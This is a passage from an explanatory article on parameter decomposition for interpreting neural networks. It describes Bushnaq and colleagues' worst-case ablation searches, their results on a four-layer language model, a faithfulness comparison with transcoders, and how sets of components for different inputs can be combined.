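On the toy network with 40 features, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1% of the correct ones. On another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the attribution-based method had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method instead found 50 subcomponents that are nearly always needed together, which suggests a single mechanism that writes the neurons' outputs back. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a poor guess at the number of active components.

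### Worst-case ablations in a language model

Random ablations can miss combinations that are rarely sampled. If the saturating function is extended to 10 inputs, all equal to 1, and each is given an importance of 0, the output is wrong only when the 10 random multipliers add up to less than 1. This happens with probability $1/10!$, or about 1 in 3.6 million.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore added a search for harmful combinations in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). An optimizer adjusts the multipliers of the unimportant subcomponents to make the altered network's output differ as much as possible from the original's, and training then reduces that difference. Earlier decompositions trained without this step had proved vulnerable to such a search.

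The search can also miss errors, because it follows gradients with respect to the multipliers. In the function with 10 inputs, these gradients are zero wherever the multipliers add up to more than 1, so a search that started there would stay there. Removing everything unimportant at the same time would reveal the error, so that test is worth running too.

An unrestricted search would also be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add random noise of 0.01 or −0.01 to a signal. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is typically about 0.3 in size. A search that removed only the circuits adding negative noise would leave a total of about 5, even though the network uses none of these circuits on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by applying the same multipliers to many texts at once, so the search can find only flaws that recur across them.

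The decomposition covered a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, training used about 10,000, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows the model's loss on new text under different ablations. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

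| Weights used at each token | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sparse description therefore reproduces much of the model's behavior, but with a substantial loss of quality.

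The description's resistance to the search is limited. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Each search used the same multipliers for all 128 texts in a batch, so noise on a single input can't explain these failures. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant weights evidently matter. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance a faithful description needs, and suggest judging this by the ablations researchers would realistically want to make.

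Bushnaq and colleagues found evidence that transcoders can be unfaithful to a real language model. They replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with transcoders trained to reproduce its final predictions. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders, and a faithful one should do about equally well with both. The best transcoders trained on the original activations increased the loss by only 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested with the accumulated errors. Transcoders trained with the errors also failed on the original activations, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The parameter decomposition increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. This was worse than the best transcoders under the conditions they were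 trained for, but more consistent.

This does not make the decomposition unique. Across training runs with different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

### Combining descriptions of different inputs

The strict definition of an unused component also makes it possible to combine descriptions. Suppose the model needs the set of components $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and the set $S_2$ on input $x_2$. Any component in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so adding it should change nothing there:

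$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1} P_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2} P_i\Big).$$

The same holds for $x_2$, so the combined set works for both inputs. Sparse Jacobians at two inputs do not guarantee this. In Olah's example, a description that uses the memorizing feature is accurate at $p$ but gives wrong outputs for nearby points. For the language model, the search results leave it uncertain how far sets can be combined in this way.

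The combined set also lists subcomponents without the connections between them. To draw those connections, Bushnaq and colleagues went back to gradient attributions, which they acknowledge underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax. They describe the resulting graphs as showing how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given input. We cannot compute the model's output from such a graph, because it does not include the function that links the subcomponents.

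A preliminary measurement suggests this function might be manageable. Subcomponents of an MLP's input matrix interact when they feed the same neurons at the same time, and Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair interacts. In the first layer, most of these interactions were much weaker than a subcomponent's interaction with itself, and many of the strong ones involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The second layer had many more strong interactions. The researchers call the measure crude, and it does not show how much any interaction affects the model's output.
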